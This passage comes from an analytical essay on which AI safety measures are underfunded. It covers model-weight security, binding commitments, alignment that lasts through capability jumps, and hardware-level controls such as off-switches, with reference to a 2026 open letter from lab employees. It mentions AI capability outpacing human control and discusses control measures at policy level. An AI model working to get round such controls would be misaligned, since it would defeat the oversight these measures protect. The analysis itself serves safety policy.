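| Weight security | Yes, through numbered levels and draft standards | Standards are advancing, but leading developers remain at or just below SL3 |
| Advance commitments | The wording is, but not whether a company will keep its word | Many promises, few outside checks |
| Safe behaviour built in during training | No, since nobody can show that it will last through a jump | The largest AI safety grant and many of the researchers |
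| Hardware-level controls | Yes, since a rule can specify what a chip must do | Little known funding for research |

Officials can already discuss weight security in detail. NIST's agenda for a July 2026 workshop included talks on SL5 and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), NIST published a draft on data-centre security in August that carries out part of the US government's AI Action Plan. Chip rules have reached Congress. Yet developers are still vulnerable to skilled state hackers, and most chip controls are still proposals. Alignment that lasts through a jump in capability is much harder to demonstrate, but alignment research has attracted far more known philanthropic money than chip controls have.

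The explanation could still be partly right if progress on these measures is hard to see, even when the problem itself is obvious. An evaluation team can publish a score next month, while a security team that prevents a theft has nothing to show for it. This may well influence a manager who has to defend a budget. But ordinary corporate security has the same difficulty, and companies still pay for it when they expect to bear the losses themselves.

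### Competition, long lead times and harm to others

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They added that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

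This is first-hand evidence that an important group of measures is missing. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so people at the top of the industry were aware of the problem. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, commented that people could manage the risks of an intelligence explosion only if they built the tools "before we need them". But the statement doesn't rank safety measures, and its signatories aren't a representative sample of the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 533 signatories from Anthropic in a copy of the list with 1,134 names.

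The employees' own explanation is that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in the same way. Unlike illegibility, competition explains why leaders who understand the danger keep going. It also explains why companies write promises more readily than they accept binding ones. The pressure isn't absolute, though. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

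Some of the benefits also go to people other than the developer. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion, and that better security would cost $10 billion and lower the chance of theft by 50 percentage points. The security would reduce the developer's expected losses by only $2.5 billion, so the developer doesn't pay for it, even though it would reduce society's expected losses by $25 billion. The developer would spend too little even if everyone understood the problem perfectly, so clearer explanations would help only if they led a government to require the security or pay for it.

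Long lead times discourage spending in another way. A company that expects powerful AI within two years has little reason to fund a chip that will take four years to reach its data centres. That makes sense if its forecast is right, but forecasts vary widely, and operators are building more data centres in the meantime.

The main shortage may be of people rather than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and reports that there are more promising projects than people to run them. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new safety organisations, refers to "critical, basic problems that no one owns". Measures that require security engineers, chip designers and officials to work together seem especially likely to have no owner.

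### A verdict on each class

The claim that the field spends too little is strongest for securing model weights against theft. Experts rate this work as important, and the leading developers' defences fall well short of what would stop a capable state. Developers underinvest partly because security is expensive, and also because they face competition and others would bear most of the harm from a theft. Legibility, the reason given for the claim, explains little, because governments already have clear security levels and draft standards to work with. Philanthropists can pay for standards and designs, but companies or governments would have to pay for secure buildings.

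**Advance commitments.** Companies have made many promises, but too little is done to make them binding and check that companies keep them. One of the few large sums meant for inspection is a Survival and Flourishing Fund prize of $5 million to $20 million, which Manifund describes as rewarding inspections between frontier AI companies. The imbalance may be worse because anyone can read a promise, but finding out whether a company is keeping it takes access and expertise. Competition is the better explanation, since a company that accepts strict inspection when its rivals don't could fall behind.

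Alignment research, which includes work on building safe behaviour in during training, is not neglected as a whole compared with evaluations. A more plausible gap is in testing whether good behaviour lasts through a large rise in ability. By the start of November 2026, a fund for research on corrigibility had awarded about $207,000 in grants and prizes, according to Manifund. That is about an eighth of 1% of Resolution's grant, although other organisations also study corrigibility and Resolution may do so too. The explanation that fits best is that a researcher can't easily prove to a funder that a model will stay safe after a jump that hasn't happened. But nobody knows which line of research would work, so it is hard to say how much more money this work merits.

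Known funding for research on hardware-level controls is small, and prototypes are cheap compared with data centres or frontier models. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's original backer, lists off-switches and hardware controls among his priorities, but the fund doesn't publish how much it spends on them. Spending tens of millions of dollars to find out which designs resist tampering would be easy to justify, but requiring the controls in every AI chip would be much harder until researchers have those results and governments have agreed on who would hold the keys.
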